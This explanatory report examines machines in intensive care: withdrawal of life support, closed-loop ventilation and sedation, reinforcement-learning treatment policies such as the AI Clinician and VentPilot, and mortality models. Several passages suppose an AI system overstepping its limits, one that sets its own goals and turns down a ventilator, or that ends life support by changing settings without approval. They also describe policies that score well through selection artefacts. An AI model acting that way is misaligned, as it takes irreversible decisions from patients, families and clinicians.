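# Robots and AI in intensive care: decisions about life support, scarce resources and pain relief

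## What is decided in intensive care, and what would it mean for a machine to decide it?

An intensive care unit (ICU) is the part of a hospital that treats people whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Its staff can support or replace several organs at once. A ventilator pushes air into the lungs, a dialysis machine cleans the blood, and drugs from infusion pumps keep blood pressure from falling too low. These treatments, called life support, keep a patient alive while doctors treat the underlying illness, which often does not respond. Rußwurm reports in *Time-Limited Trials in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) that about 16% of intensive care patients die during treatment, and that only half of those who need ventilation or dialysis survive longer than six months.

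*Variability in forgoing life-sustaining treatment practices in critically Ill patients* puts ICU mortality worldwide at up to 23% and reports that most of these deaths follow a decision to forgo life support. Birdwell writes in *Compassionate extubation and beyond* that roughly a fifth of all deaths in the United States occur during or shortly after a stay in intensive care, and that around 40% of deaths in intensive care involve withdrawal of life support.

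### One patient's stay

A hypothetical woman of 82 reaches hospital with severe pneumonia, confused and short of breath. The first decision is whether to admit her to the ICU. Joynt and Schwarz (2026) write in *Admission to intensive care* that this depends mainly on her chances of recovering from organ failure, and that doctors decide whether to offer admission. She may refuse even if she will die as a result, but in most Western countries she may not insist on treatment that doctors consider medically unsound. To refuse, she needs capacity, which means being able to understand the information, appreciate the consequences, reason about them and express a choice. Doctors assess capacity for the particular decision, and few critically ill patients of her age have it. If the unit is short of beds, doctors must triage, and fair distribution among all the patients who need a place takes priority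 over her wishes.

Suppose the doctors admit her, sedate her and pass a breathing tube into her windpipe. Every day, staff then make dozens of smaller decisions without consulting the family, such as how much oxygen to give, how much pressure to use and how fast the pump should deliver the drug that supports her circulation. Doctors set the targets, and nurses (in some countries respiratory therapists) make many of the adjustments. This division of labour varies. In the studies that *Nurse-led weaning protocols* reviews, doctors in the comparison groups judged when a patient was ready to come off the ventilator. In the other groups, nurses followed a written protocol, which replaced part of the doctor's judgement. In some of the studies, patients who met the criteria went on to a test of breathing for themselves that lasted 30 to 120 minutes.

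Pain relief is a separate decision. Analgesia relieves pain, while sedation lowers awareness or agitation, so a sedated patient may be in pain even when lying still. The woman cannot describe what she feels, so her nurse has to infer it from her face, her movements and whether she breathes against the ventilator. The nurse then raises or lowers the opioid dose within a range a doctor has prescribed.

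After two days she is no better, and the doctors cannot tell her daughter whether she will recover. They propose a time-limited trial. *Defining the Time-limited Trial for Patients with Critical Illness* (Kruser, Ashana and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a joint plan between clinicians and the patient or surrogate (someone who speaks for a patient who cannot) to use life support for a set period. The patient's response then informs a choice between continuing towards recovery, changing to comfort care alone, and extending the trial. The definition is based on a literature search, committee discussion and a two-round survey of 100 people with expertise in such trials, most of them doctors. ICU clinicians lead the trial, and it does not routinely need an ethics consultation.

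Published advice varies widely on how long a trial of treatment should last. Joynt and Schwarz cite 24 to 72 hours for acute conditions, especially in terminal patients, 3 to 7 days for brain injury from lack of oxygen, and up to 14 days for stroke. For pneumonia, the agreed signs of progress might include blood lactate, organ failure scores and continued dependence on circulatory support, all of which a computer could read. After a stroke, they would be wakefulness and responsiveness, which are harder to measure. Even a plan with a date and a list of numbers leaves something to decide. Joynt and Schwarz have the team withdraw treatment at the time limit if it is failing. Kruser and colleagues allow an extension, and they cite a study in which clinicians regarded surrogates who asked for more time as an obstacle. There is still little high-quality evidence that these trials improve on routine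 practice.

### Who decides whether to stop

If the trial fails, the daughter has to say what her mother would have chosen. If nobody knows, which is common, she and the doctors fall back on her mother's best interests. Becerra-Bolaños, Vega-Rodríguez and colleagues, in *Withdrawal/Withholding of Life-Sustaining Therapies in the Intensive Care Unit*, give an estimate that 1.6% of patients in Spanish ICUs have an advance directive, a legal document recording their wishes for such a situation. In other countries, the patient's wishes are unknown in more than 40% of cases. Across the studies they cite, the share of decisions in which families took part ranged from 2% to 90%.

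That range partly reflects national custom. *ESICM guidelines on end of life and palliative care* notes that clinicians share the decision with the family in some countries and make it alone in others. The law on who may withdraw treatment also differs. Sweden gives doctors considerable discretion. Ahlerup, Malmgren and colleagues (2026) surveyed doctors who treat critically ill children in *Swedish Intensive Care Physicians' Attitudes Towards Withholding or Withdrawing Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, and 73% of respondents thought it ethically acceptable to withdraw life support against the wishes of both the child and the guardians. Only 55 of the 360 doctors approached replied, so the figure is rough.

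An ethics committee or consultation service normally advises the doctor, who gives the order. Its role is clearest when the patient has no surrogate. Wiesen, Donatelli and colleagues (2021) discuss such a case in *Medical, Ethical and Legal Considerations When a Patient Lacks Decision-Making Capacity*. A 78-year-old woman with severe dementia and septic shock has no directive, relatives or friends, and her doctor favours comfort care. They suggest that temporary ventilation could allow time to look for anyone who knows her values. A social worker joins the search, the ethics service reviews the case and makes recommendations, and a second, independent doctor can confirm the plan. The treating doctor still has to judge whether treatment would benefit her.

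In the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines on Adult End-of-Life Care in the ICU*, Marshall, Davis and Fogelman (2025) want every unit to have a standard process for identifying and documenting the legal surrogate, including for patients who have none. They also suggest, on low-certainty evidence, early consultation with palliative care or ethics services when a patient may no longer benefit from intensive care, and hospital policies for disputes over futile treatment, meaning treatment that someone judges unable to achieve a worthwhile aim. Only two of their suggestions rest on moderate-certainty evidence, and none on high-certainty evidence. One is to use structured tools for shared decisions, such as meeting plans and paper or web-based decision aids. The other is to withdraw life support by protocol, with staff assessing and treating symptoms before, during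 and after removal of the breathing tube. The evidence is similarly limited in *European Society of Intensive Care Medicine guidelines on end of life* (Kesecioglu, Rusinova and colleagues, 2024), which contains eight evidence-based recommendations, six of them based on low-level evidence, and 19 expert opinions.

Suppose the daughter and the team agree to stop. Staff can withdraw a ventilator in two main ways. In terminal weaning, they reduce the support in steps and often leave the tube in place until death. In terminal extubation, they stop ventilation quickly and remove the tube. The choice seems to depend heavily on who is on duty. Efstathiou, Diridis and colleagues (2025), in *Intensive care clinicians’ experiences of palliative withdrawal of mechanical ventilation*, interviewed 22 clinicians from two British units and found firm supporters of extubation working alongside colleagues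 who would never consider it. A systematic review they cite found extubation rates between 6% and 83%.

A protocol narrows that variation, and one randomised trial suggests it also helps patients. In Wayne State University's *An Algorithmic Approach to Ventilator Withdrawal at the End of Life*, ICUs began with usual care and switched, in random order, to an algorithm. The bedside nurse carried it out, guided by an objective measure of respiratory distress. The trial excluded patients who were conscious and cognitively intact. Under the algorithm, patients showed less distress and received smaller doses of opioids and sedatives. They also died about 16 hours sooner on average, but the drugs are unlikely to be the reason, since the doses were smaller.

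A decision about organ donation may remain. If the woman's organs are suitable, and either she had agreed to donate or her daughter consents where the law allows it, surgeons can retrieve them after her heart has stopped and a doctor has declared death. Organs deteriorate as the circulation fails, so a slow death can rule donation out. Clinicians may feel a conflict between caring for the dying patient and helping the people waiting for organs. *Intensive End-of-Life Care* lists this conflict among the particular difficulties of withdrawal. The usual safeguard is to decide on withdrawing life support first, and separately from donation.

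### Stopping and not starting

Doctors could have limited the woman's treatment by withholding life support, which means not starting or not increasing it, or by withdrawing it, which means stopping it after it has begun. Medical ethics guidance in the United States and the United Kingdom treats the two as morally the same, as *Burying our mistakes* points out. In *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test*, Wilkinson, Butcherine and Savulescu (2019) define this view as the claim that if it is permissible to withhold a treatment, it is also permissible to withdraw it once it has started, other things being equal.

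Wilkinson and colleagues' main example is a baby born at 23 weeks, with a 40% chance of survival and, if she survives, a 15–20% chance of severe neurological impairment. Her doctors would have agreed not to resuscitate her at birth, but her parents, who had no time to think, asked for full treatment. A week later the odds are unchanged and the parents want to stop, but the doctors refuse. Yet the likely outcome of non-treatment, the doctors' intention and the cause of death would be the same at both moments. Wilkinson and colleagues also find it absurd that doctors who see a difference might feel entitled to leave a ventilator off if it came loose by accident, yet refuse to disconnect it themselves. They call the preference for withholding treatment over withdrawing it "withdrawal aversion" and suspect it is a cognitive bias. It can keep patients on treatment that no longer helps them, and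 it can lead doctors who expect to find stopping impossible to decline to start treatment that might have worked.

Lars Ursin, the philosopher Wilkinson and colleagues are answering, argues that withdrawing treatment is an act while withholding it is an omission, that patients make plans around treatment they already have, and that a doctor who starts treatment takes on a responsibility. The point about plans has little force for an unconscious patient on a ventilator. Wilkinson and colleagues reply to the first point that most legal systems class both as omissions. This reply is limited, because a court can choose the label to reach the result it wants. Their better reply is that classing a decision as an act or an omission does not show whether a given patient should have the treatment.

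They do accept four kinds of case in which other things are not equal. The prognosis may have changed since treatment began; the patient or family may object more to stopping treatment than to not starting it; the patient may have a claim to own the device, as with an artificial leg; or removal may mean invading the body, as with an implanted pacemaker. Changed prognosis matters most in intensive care, and it often favours starting and then stopping, because the patient's response to treatment provides information that a time-limited trial depends on.

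Clinicians are divided on whether withdrawing life support differs ethically from withholding it, though the surveys did not all use the same question. In the Swedish survey, 89% agreed that there is no ethical difference. In *Attitudes, beliefs, and practices toward end-of-life care among physicians in sub-Saharan Africa*, only 21% did, although 47% of the same doctors accepted that ethicists were moving towards that view. In *Withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments in intensive care units in Lebanon*, most intensivists (75%) found withdrawal more difficult to practise, though they may not have thought it ethically worse. They described it as the more active step, which would definitely bring on death and might look like euthanasia to families or lead to legal trouble. A nurse in the British interviews said of removing the tube that it "feels like you're killing them".

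If the equivalence view is right, continuing treatment is as much a decision as stopping it. But continuing is easier to overlook, because a ventilator runs until somebody changes it. Seventy-six percent of the Swedish doctors said that discussions about limiting a child's treatment often come too late.

### From prediction to authority

A machine could be involved at any of four levels, each of which gives it more of the decision than the one below. At the lowest level, the machine makes a prediction, which affects the patient only if a clinician acts on it. APACHE II, for example, is a long-established score that combines a patient's age, previous health and early test results to estimate the risk of death. According to Joynt and Schwarz, the more complex scores of this kind can take up to 24 hours to complete, which is too slow for an admission decision, and individual doctors predict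 about as well.

At the next level up, the machine recommends a decision. *Clinical Verification of A Clinical Decision Support System for Ventilator Weaning* describes a trial in Taiwan in 2008 and 2009 that randomly assigned 380 patients to weaning on a doctor's judgement alone or with the help of software. In the software group, weaning began if the program predicted success and the attending doctor confirmed it. This is ordinary decision support because the doctor had to confirm the prediction.

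If a clinician no longer has to confirm each change, the machine acts within limits that the clinician has set. Some ventilator modes already do this by closed-loop control. The clinician enters a target, such as the volume of air the patient should receive each minute, and a ceiling on pressure. The device then measures the patient's breathing, compares it with the target and adjusts the pressure by itself. Because nobody approves the individual changes, it is an autonomous system in the practical sense. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, define autonomy more strictly, as the ability to pursue goals in unfamiliar circumstances without complete outside control. They class performing a pre-specified task in a stable environment as only automation. By that standard the ventilator mode is probably automation, though it can still hurt a patient if the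 target is wrong.

At the highest level, the machine sets its own goals. The example has to be imaginary: a system that detects that the woman's kidneys have failed, changes the aim of her care from recovery to comfort, and turns down the ventilator. This differs in kind from the Wayne State algorithm, where people had already decided to withdraw ventilation and the nurse followed rules for doing it gently. A machine might one day take over the nurse's steps without playing any part in the decision to begin.

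None of this depends much on whether the machine looks like a robot. Hutler and colleagues loosely define robots as systems that can move around, gather information and communicate in speech, and a ventilator hardly fits that definition. But in terminal weaning, the British clinicians commonly lowered the oxygen to 21%, the level in ordinary air, and removed the pressure that supports each breath and holds the lungs open, all of which are settings on a machine already connected to the patient. The rate at which an infusion pump delivers a blood-pressure drug is also a setting, and for some patients reducing it to zero would soon be fatal. A robot would need hands to take out a breathing tube, but to end life support by changing settings, software would need only a connection to the devices and permission to make the changes without asking anyone first.

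## What do machines already do on their own at the bedside?

Ventilation is the clearest case of a machine adjusting life support by itself. A ventilator that does this uses a closed loop. A sensor takes a reading, and a control rule uses the gap between that reading and a target to calculate a change in treatment. An actuator, such as a valve or a pump, makes the change, and limits keep the treatment within a set range whatever the rule calculates. The sensor then takes another reading and the cycle repeats. An alarm alerts a person if the device cannot reach the target or loses the sensor's signal.

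### How a ventilator adjusts itself

INTELLiVENT adaptive support ventilation, a mode already used in hospitals, runs two such loops at once, one for carbon dioxide and one for oxygen. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a critical appraisal of the mode's main trial, describes the ventilation settings. The ventilator measures carbon dioxide at the end of each breath out, and a light sensor, usually on a finger, measures how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The clinician chooses a preset to suit the illness. The normal preset aims for 35 to 45 mmHg of carbon dioxide and an oxygen saturation of 92 to 96%. The preset for brain injury holds carbon dioxide close to 35 mmHg and oxygen saturation at 95 to 99%.

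Suppose the 82-year-old woman with pneumonia is on the normal preset and her carbon dioxide climbs to 50. The ventilator gives her more air each minute, using two published formulas to find the combination of breath depth and rate that should take the least work and put the least mechanical power into her lungs. If her oxygen saturation drops below 92%, the other loop adjusts the oxygen concentration and the pressure that holds her lungs open between breaths. Clinicians can override the preset at any time, and for patients with brain injuries they set that pressure themselves.

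The device can also start to wean her. It lowers its support in steps and lets her carbon dioxide run about 5 mmHg higher, which strengthens her urge to breathe. Once it detects five spontaneous breaths in a row, it adapts its support to them. If her breathing weakens or stops, or her oxygen level or circulation becomes unstable, it restores the earlier level of support. It can also run the breathing test that comes before the tube is removed, and end it early if she fails, but a clinician still decides whether to take the tube out.

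### The ACTiVE trial

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports ACTiVE, the first large randomised trial of such a system. Between October 2020 and June 2025, seven ICUs in the Netherlands and Switzerland enrolled adults who had been on a ventilator for less than an hour and would probably need it for at least a day. Such patients can rarely consent, so the researchers enrolled them first and sought written consent within 72 hours. The analysis excluded about a fifth of each group because nobody gave consent, which left 602 patients on INTELLiVENT and 599 on conventional ventilation.

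The conventional group received good care. Staff followed a protocol that limited the size and pressure of each breath, and they checked at least three times a day whether a patient could manage with less support. Both groups had the same protocols for sedation and weaning.

The main outcome was ventilator-free days, meaning the number of days in the first 28 that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. A patient who dies scores zero, so that an early death is not counted as a recovery.

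| Outcome | Closed-loop | Conventional | Comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median ventilator-free days | 16.7 | 16.3 | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) |
| Deaths within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% | Hazard ratio 1.04 (0.86 to 1.25) |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.7 days longer (0.0 to 1.4) |
| Severe lack of oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% | Not significant after correction |
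| Need for rescue treatment | 14.4% | 20.3% | Not significant after correction |

The interval for the main outcome includes 1, the value for no difference. Patients on the automated mode had slightly more ventilator-free days at the median, but the survivors among them spent slightly longer on the ventilator. The researchers sized the trial to detect a gain of 1.5 days, so it could have missed a smaller effect in either direction.

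In the safety results, fewer patients on the automated mode had severely low oxygen or severely high carbon dioxide, and fewer needed rescue measures such as being turned onto their front. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes compared. The automated mode also kept patients in better ventilation zones by a predefined measure (odds ratio 1.5, 1.43 to 1.57), but only 13% of patients had enough data for that analysis, and the measure is partly subjective.

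The Bottom Line concludes that the trial establishes that automated modes are safe. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the safety outcomes were exploratory and the trial excluded people with severe obesity, restrictive lung disease and several neuromuscular disorders. Still, the typical patient in the automated group spent 96% of the time in that mode, with no clear sign of harm. The more interesting limitation may be that the comparison group was treated by expert teams working to a strict protocol. Automation did no better than those teams, but ACTiVE did not test whether it might do better than an overstretched unit or could free staff for other work.

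The study also did not test decisions about ending life support. More than a third of the patients died within 28 days, many presumably after a decision to forgo treatment, but the ventilator mode had no part in those decisions.

### Automated sedation

A closed loop for sedation has the same parts. Electrodes on the forehead record brain activity, and a monitor converts it into the bispectral index, a number from 0 (no detectable activity) to 100 (fully awake). The control rule compares the index with a target and changes the speed of a pump that delivers propofol, a drug that lowers awareness but does not relieve pain.

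Most of the evidence comes from operating theatres. In *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 180 surgical patients to automatic or manual control of propofol. The automatic system scored better at keeping the bispectral index (BIS) close to its target. McSleepy, a system from McGill University in Montreal, controls unconsciousness, pain relief and muscle relaxation together. According to *Advances in the Application of AI Robots in Critical Care* (2024), it managed 80% of heart operations in a pilot study without manual control (confidence interval 53% to 95%).

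Intensive care is a harder setting because sedation may last for days and failing organs change how quickly the body clears the drug. A device that holds a patient at a fixed depth of sedation also automates a practice that many units are trying to reduce. In ACTiVE, for example, both groups put pain relief before sleep-inducing drugs, and staff were encouraged to interrupt sedation every day.

The studies in ICUs are small. *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation* (Neckebroek, Ionescu and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of calculating the propofol dose after surgery in an open-label, non-randomised pilot. A more recent trial in Chile, NCT06187545, enrolled only patients who needed deep sedation for more than 48 hours. The trial tracker Syfrah (2024) lists a design in which 20 patients each receive five hours of usual sedation and five hours under a prototype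 closed loop, in random order. The main outcome is the rate of propofol infusion in the fifth hour. The trial finished in August 2025, but its record, last updated that November, contains no results. A good result would show that the prototype can reduce propofol use over five hours, but not that the patients were free of pain, which the index does not measure.

### Learning a treatment policy from old records

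Engineers wrote the rules for these devices in advance. For many other ICU decisions nobody knows the right rule, and researchers have tried to learn one from data with reinforcement learning. The program searches for a policy, a rule that assigns an action (the next treatment) to every state (the patient's condition at one moment). A reward scores the result.

A program learning a game can try moves and see what happens. Nobody would let it experiment on patients in that way, so researchers train it on records of past care. From these they estimate P(s′ | s, a), the probability that a patient in state s who receives treatment a will next be in state s′. The value of choosing treatment a in state s is then:

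Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here R is any immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of the next state under the current policy, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. The sum covers every state that could follow. The program calculates these values for its current policy, assigns each state the treatment with the highest Q, and repeats until no change improves the policy.

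The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure, but the best balance for a given patient is uncertain, and ordinary trials have not settled it. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* mentions the criticism that trials of vasopressin, a vasopressor, usually focus on a particularly sick group and may miss the benefit of timing the drug to the individual.

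The AI Clinician, Komorowski's model, learned from 17,083 patients in Boston ICUs. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* explains that the system split each stay into four-hour blocks, sorted each block into one of 750 states, and suggested a dose of fluid and a dose of noradrenaline, the usual vasopressor. The system was rewarded for survival at 90 days, and a treatment's average return could range from −100 to +100. It recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors had given.

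### Judging a policy that nobody has followed

To estimate whether that policy would have saved lives, the researchers had to use data from patients whom doctors had treated by their own judgement. This is called off-policy evaluation. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose recorded care more closely resembles what the program would have done. At each step, it divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that doctors would choose it. The product of these ratios over the whole stay is the patient's weight, and the estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the outcomes.

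Few patients receive treatment that matches the program's choices for long. A stay in this dataset lasted about 14 steps on average. If doctors had a 50% chance of agreeing with the program at each step, only about one patient in 16,000 would match throughout, or roughly one person in the dataset. In practice, evaluations relax the requirement for a complete match, but the estimate still relies on a minority of patients, who may not be typical.

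Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, showed how badly scoring a treatment policy can go wrong. In most runs, a policy of never giving any drug scored higher than what the doctors had done. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the method excludes every patient who received a drug, so only the healthiest patients represent the no-drug policy. Their own policy recommended plenty of vasopressor, so it could not simply have learned to withhold drugs.

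The reply answers that charge, but it accepts that a policy can score well because of which patients remain in the calculation. The same selection could affect a policy that does give drugs, and it would be harder to spot there.

*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises a related problem with rare treatments from Jeter and colleagues' critique. Doctors give the sickest patients the usual treatment, and many of those patients die, so the program assigns that treatment a low value. An unusual treatment given to only a handful of patients can look excellent because a few of them happened to survive. Komorowski and colleagues say they guarded against this by allowing only treatments that doctors chose relatively often. By their own count, more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third of the total, at most 5% had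 chosen it.

They made two better points in their defence. Jeter and colleagues had not reproduced the AI Clinician, because they had built a different model from only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. And raising blood pressure, which the critics wanted to make the program's short-term goal, can improve a patient's readings while worsening long-term survival. The team's simulation was a weaker argument. It generated 2.5 million stays in which 22.47% of patients died, close to the 22.5% in the records. But the simulated patients had received the doctors' treatment, so the match is little evidence of what would happen under the program's.

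The four-hour blocks are another weakness, since a patient in septic shock can deteriorate within minutes. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that the interval was coarse. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* suggests a more serious problem than lost detail. In a simulated trial, programs trained on a fixed timetable adapted poorly when decisions came at irregular times. Retrospective evaluation could not reveal this if the test data followed the same timetable.

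Some patients in intensive care records were dying after their doctors had decided to stop life support, and their vasopressor doses fell as their condition worsened. A program trained to imitate doctors could learn to reduce the drug for anyone with similar readings. Rewarding the program for survival discourages this, but it counts every death as a failure, including one the patient would have preferred to more treatment. Jeter and colleagues imagined a policy that withdraws treatment because a patient has many other illnesses. Komorowski and colleagues answered that their ranking of the measurements behind the program's choices would expose such a policy, although they agreed that it could not explain the choice made for an individual patient.

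They also insisted that the AI Clinician was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) have since checked it against four defined clinical hazards. Syfrah (2023) describes how the team has also moved it towards bedside use. Off-duty doctors first reviewed its suggestions on batches of patient data. The software was then to run live beside patients in four London ICUs, where doctors would record whether they agreed with each dose, whether they would change their prescription, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. The team planned to enrol 64 participants and exclude patients whose treatment already had a ceiling. The study's registration has not been updated since February 2023 and shows no results.

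### VentPilot and its extra days

Researchers have applied the same approach to ventilators. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* presents VentAI, which chose oxygen concentration, breath size and the pressure between breaths in four-hour steps. Its estimated return was 83.3, against 51.1 for the doctors, on the program's own reward scale, which does not translate directly into lives saved. VentAI also changed the settings more often than clinicians did. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, have since worked on better rewards and off-policy evaluation for ventilation.

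The newest of these systems, VentPilot, recommends ventilator settings. Lee and colleagues from Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and New York University published it on October 1, 2026. It was trained using both recorded outcomes and intensive care doctors' preferences. The study included 4,296 adults: 3,002 to develop the system, 283 to test it in Seoul and 1,011 to test it at Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care had more closely resembled VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, examines VentPilot in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026).

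No patient in either group received treatment guided by VentPilot. The comparison is between patients whose doctors happened to choose settings similar to VentPilot's and patients whose doctors did not, and doctors do not choose settings at random. For example, a patient with mild pneumonia might do well on gentle, standard settings, which a sensible program would also recommend, and come off the ventilator in three days. A patient whose lungs are stiff and filling with fluid might need high pressures and repeated improvisation. Agreement with the program is therefore partly a sign of milder illness, which would have led to more ventilator-free days anyway.

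Lee and colleagues weighted the comparison to allow for differences of this kind, but weighting can correct only for recorded differences. If a doctor changed a setting because the patient looked exhausted, and nobody wrote that down, the analysis cannot account for it. The size of the figures is also a reason for caution. ACTiVE was designed to detect a gain of 1.5 days and found no significant difference. VentPilot is a different system, and the comparison is loose, but a 5.0-day advantage from a change of settings would be remarkable. The larger figure also comes from the smaller group.

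VentPilot did better than clinicians on a separate test, fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the return from each state and treatment if the new policy took over from the next step. The method starts with a rough guess, adds the recorded reward to the predicted value of what follows, refits the model to the result and repeats. Unlike importance sampling, it can use patients whose treatment differed from the recommendation, but it relies on the model's predictions of what would have happened under the recommended treatment. It also cannot account for anything missing from the records. The result is again in units of reward and is not the source of the 5.0-day figure.

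A randomised trial would avoid the problem, because chance would decide whose doctors received the advice. Lee and colleagues call for further clinical evaluation, but randomised trials are scarce throughout the field. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review from September 2026, finds that most ICU AI models remain in development or validation, with little prospective use. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reaches a similar view of programs that guide fluids. It accepts them as decision support but calls for stronger evidence before they act unsupervised. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave critical care physicians AI advice, but it scored their choices on patient cases against expert ratings and did not follow patients whose treatment the advice had changed.

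The best prospective evidence is for warning systems. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which flags possible sepsis but leaves treatment to staff. The study covered more than 590,000 patient encounters, and hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. This too is an association, since staff may respond faster to some patients than to others.

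### Robots and language models

The machines that most resemble robots have the least control over treatment. *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, by Teng, Ding and See, reviews 33 studies published up to the end of 2021, 21 of them on telepresence. The usual telepresence robot, the RP-7, has a screen, cameras and sockets for instruments such as a stethoscope, and a doctor elsewhere controls it. The other studies covered rehabilitation, ultrasound examination, and preparing and delivering drugs. The review reports reductions of between 25% and 59% in deaths and complications with telepresence, but those figures come from two observational studies. Any benefit probably came from the doctor on the screen, who reached the patient sooner than one who had to travel.

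*Advances in the Application of AI Robots in Critical Care*, which searched the literature up to May 2023, covers 21 projects and describes most of them as widely deployed. It selected the most representative or widely adopted products, so they are not a fair sample of what engineers have tried. One is a frame that fits over a ventilator's touch screen and presses the buttons for a therapist outside the room, who still chooses the setting. In a simulated ICU, it cut the time for a typical adjustment from 271 to 109 seconds. This is mostly useful when the therapist would otherwise have to put on protective clothing to enter the room.

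A robot for cardiopulmonary resuscitation comes closer to autonomy. It works in a closed loop, using the carbon dioxide in the patient's breath as feedback to search for the best place to press on the chest. In a study on pigs, it did not restart significantly more hearts than people did, but the surviving animals it treated had better neurological scores after 48 hours. *Advances in the Application of AI Robots in Critical Care* also predicts a fully automated ICU from admission to discharge, though this is speculation for now.

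Clinicians seem to want more modest automation. For *Clinicians’ Perceptions and Potential Applications of Robotics for Task Automation*, Song, Sridhar and colleagues interviewed 15 nurses, doctors and other practitioners in the southeastern United States, who suggested 78 tasks for robots. Many were physical jobs such as turning patients, fetching supplies and cleaning. The clinicians considered ventilator settings unsuitable for full automation, although INTELLiVENT was already adjusting them in the ACTiVE units while the interviews took place. Perhaps clinicians object less to automation in a familiar device than when they picture a robot doing the work, but the sample is too small to say.

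Language models in acute care mainly review treatment and explain it. *Leveraging AI to Enhance How Physicians Approach Sepsis Care* (UC San Diego Health, 2026) reports a study of a model that assesses how emergency doctors have treated severe sepsis. According to Clinical Trials Arena, the doctors treated 301 patients and were randomly assigned to receive the model's feedback or not. Compliance with SEP-1, a US quality measure for sepsis care, was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it. The model agreed with expert reviewers in 92% of cases. The feedback did not significantly change admissions to intensive care or deaths within 30 days. A podcast from the Society of Critical Care Medicine discusses a chatbot that helps parents understand their child's treatment in intensive care.

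Neither of these tools places orders. It is unclear whether any ICU lets a language model order a drug or change a ventilator setting without a clinician's approval. A trial that tested feedback to doctors cannot show whether doing so would be safe.

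## Can a machine tell which patients will not recover?

When the 82-year-old woman with pneumonia reaches the end of her time-limited trial on the ventilator, her daughter and the doctors need to know how likely she is to recover if treatment continues. A prognostic model uses information such as her age, blood pressure and blood tests to estimate the probability of a particular outcome by a particular time. That outcome might be dying in the unit, dying in hospital or living independently a year later, and a model that predicts one of these well may predict another badly.

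### Ranking patients and estimating their chances

Researchers judge such a model on two separate properties, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk, and is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match actual death rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 in 100 patients given an 80% risk of death will die.

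A model can rank patients well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Halving every prediction would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but patients with an 80% risk would appear to have a 40% risk. A model that gave every patient the unit's average death rate would be well calibrated but could not rank them by risk.

For a decision about stopping treatment, calibration matters at least as much as ranking, because the daughter is asking about her mother's chances, not whether the man in the next bed is sicker. Models are often worse at calibration than at ranking. *Machine Learning–Augmented Traditional Analysis of Lactate vs Lactate-to-Albumin Ratio* (2026) tested several models on patients with sepsis using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for death, 0 for survival), where lower is better. For deaths in the ICU,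 giving every patient the average death rate would have scored 0.101, and only one of the models did better, at 0.096. *Deep learning-based in-hospital mortality prediction using long-term sequential data in ICU patients* (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.802 in a large American database, but the predicted probabilities covered too narrow a range.

### How accurate the models are

In general intensive care, models rank patients by risk of death fairly well. *HQML-ICU* (2026) cites AUROCs of about 0.85 to 0.88 for earlier models. It attributes one higher figure, 0.918, to researchers discarding survivors until deaths made up half of the data.

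A model that predicts deaths well in one hospital can fail in another. Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, took a model trained in Boston and ran it unchanged on three other databases. The AUROC was 0.868 in Bern, 0.834 across a group of American hospitals and 0.489 in Amsterdam, which is no better than guessing. Retraining on local records raised it to at least 0.955 everywhere. However, the model used data from the last 48 hours of each stay, when it is often obvious that a patient is about to die, and Pardo and colleagues warn against using the result as an early warning. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a systematic review of sepsis models, found that fewer than half of the studies tested their model on outside data.

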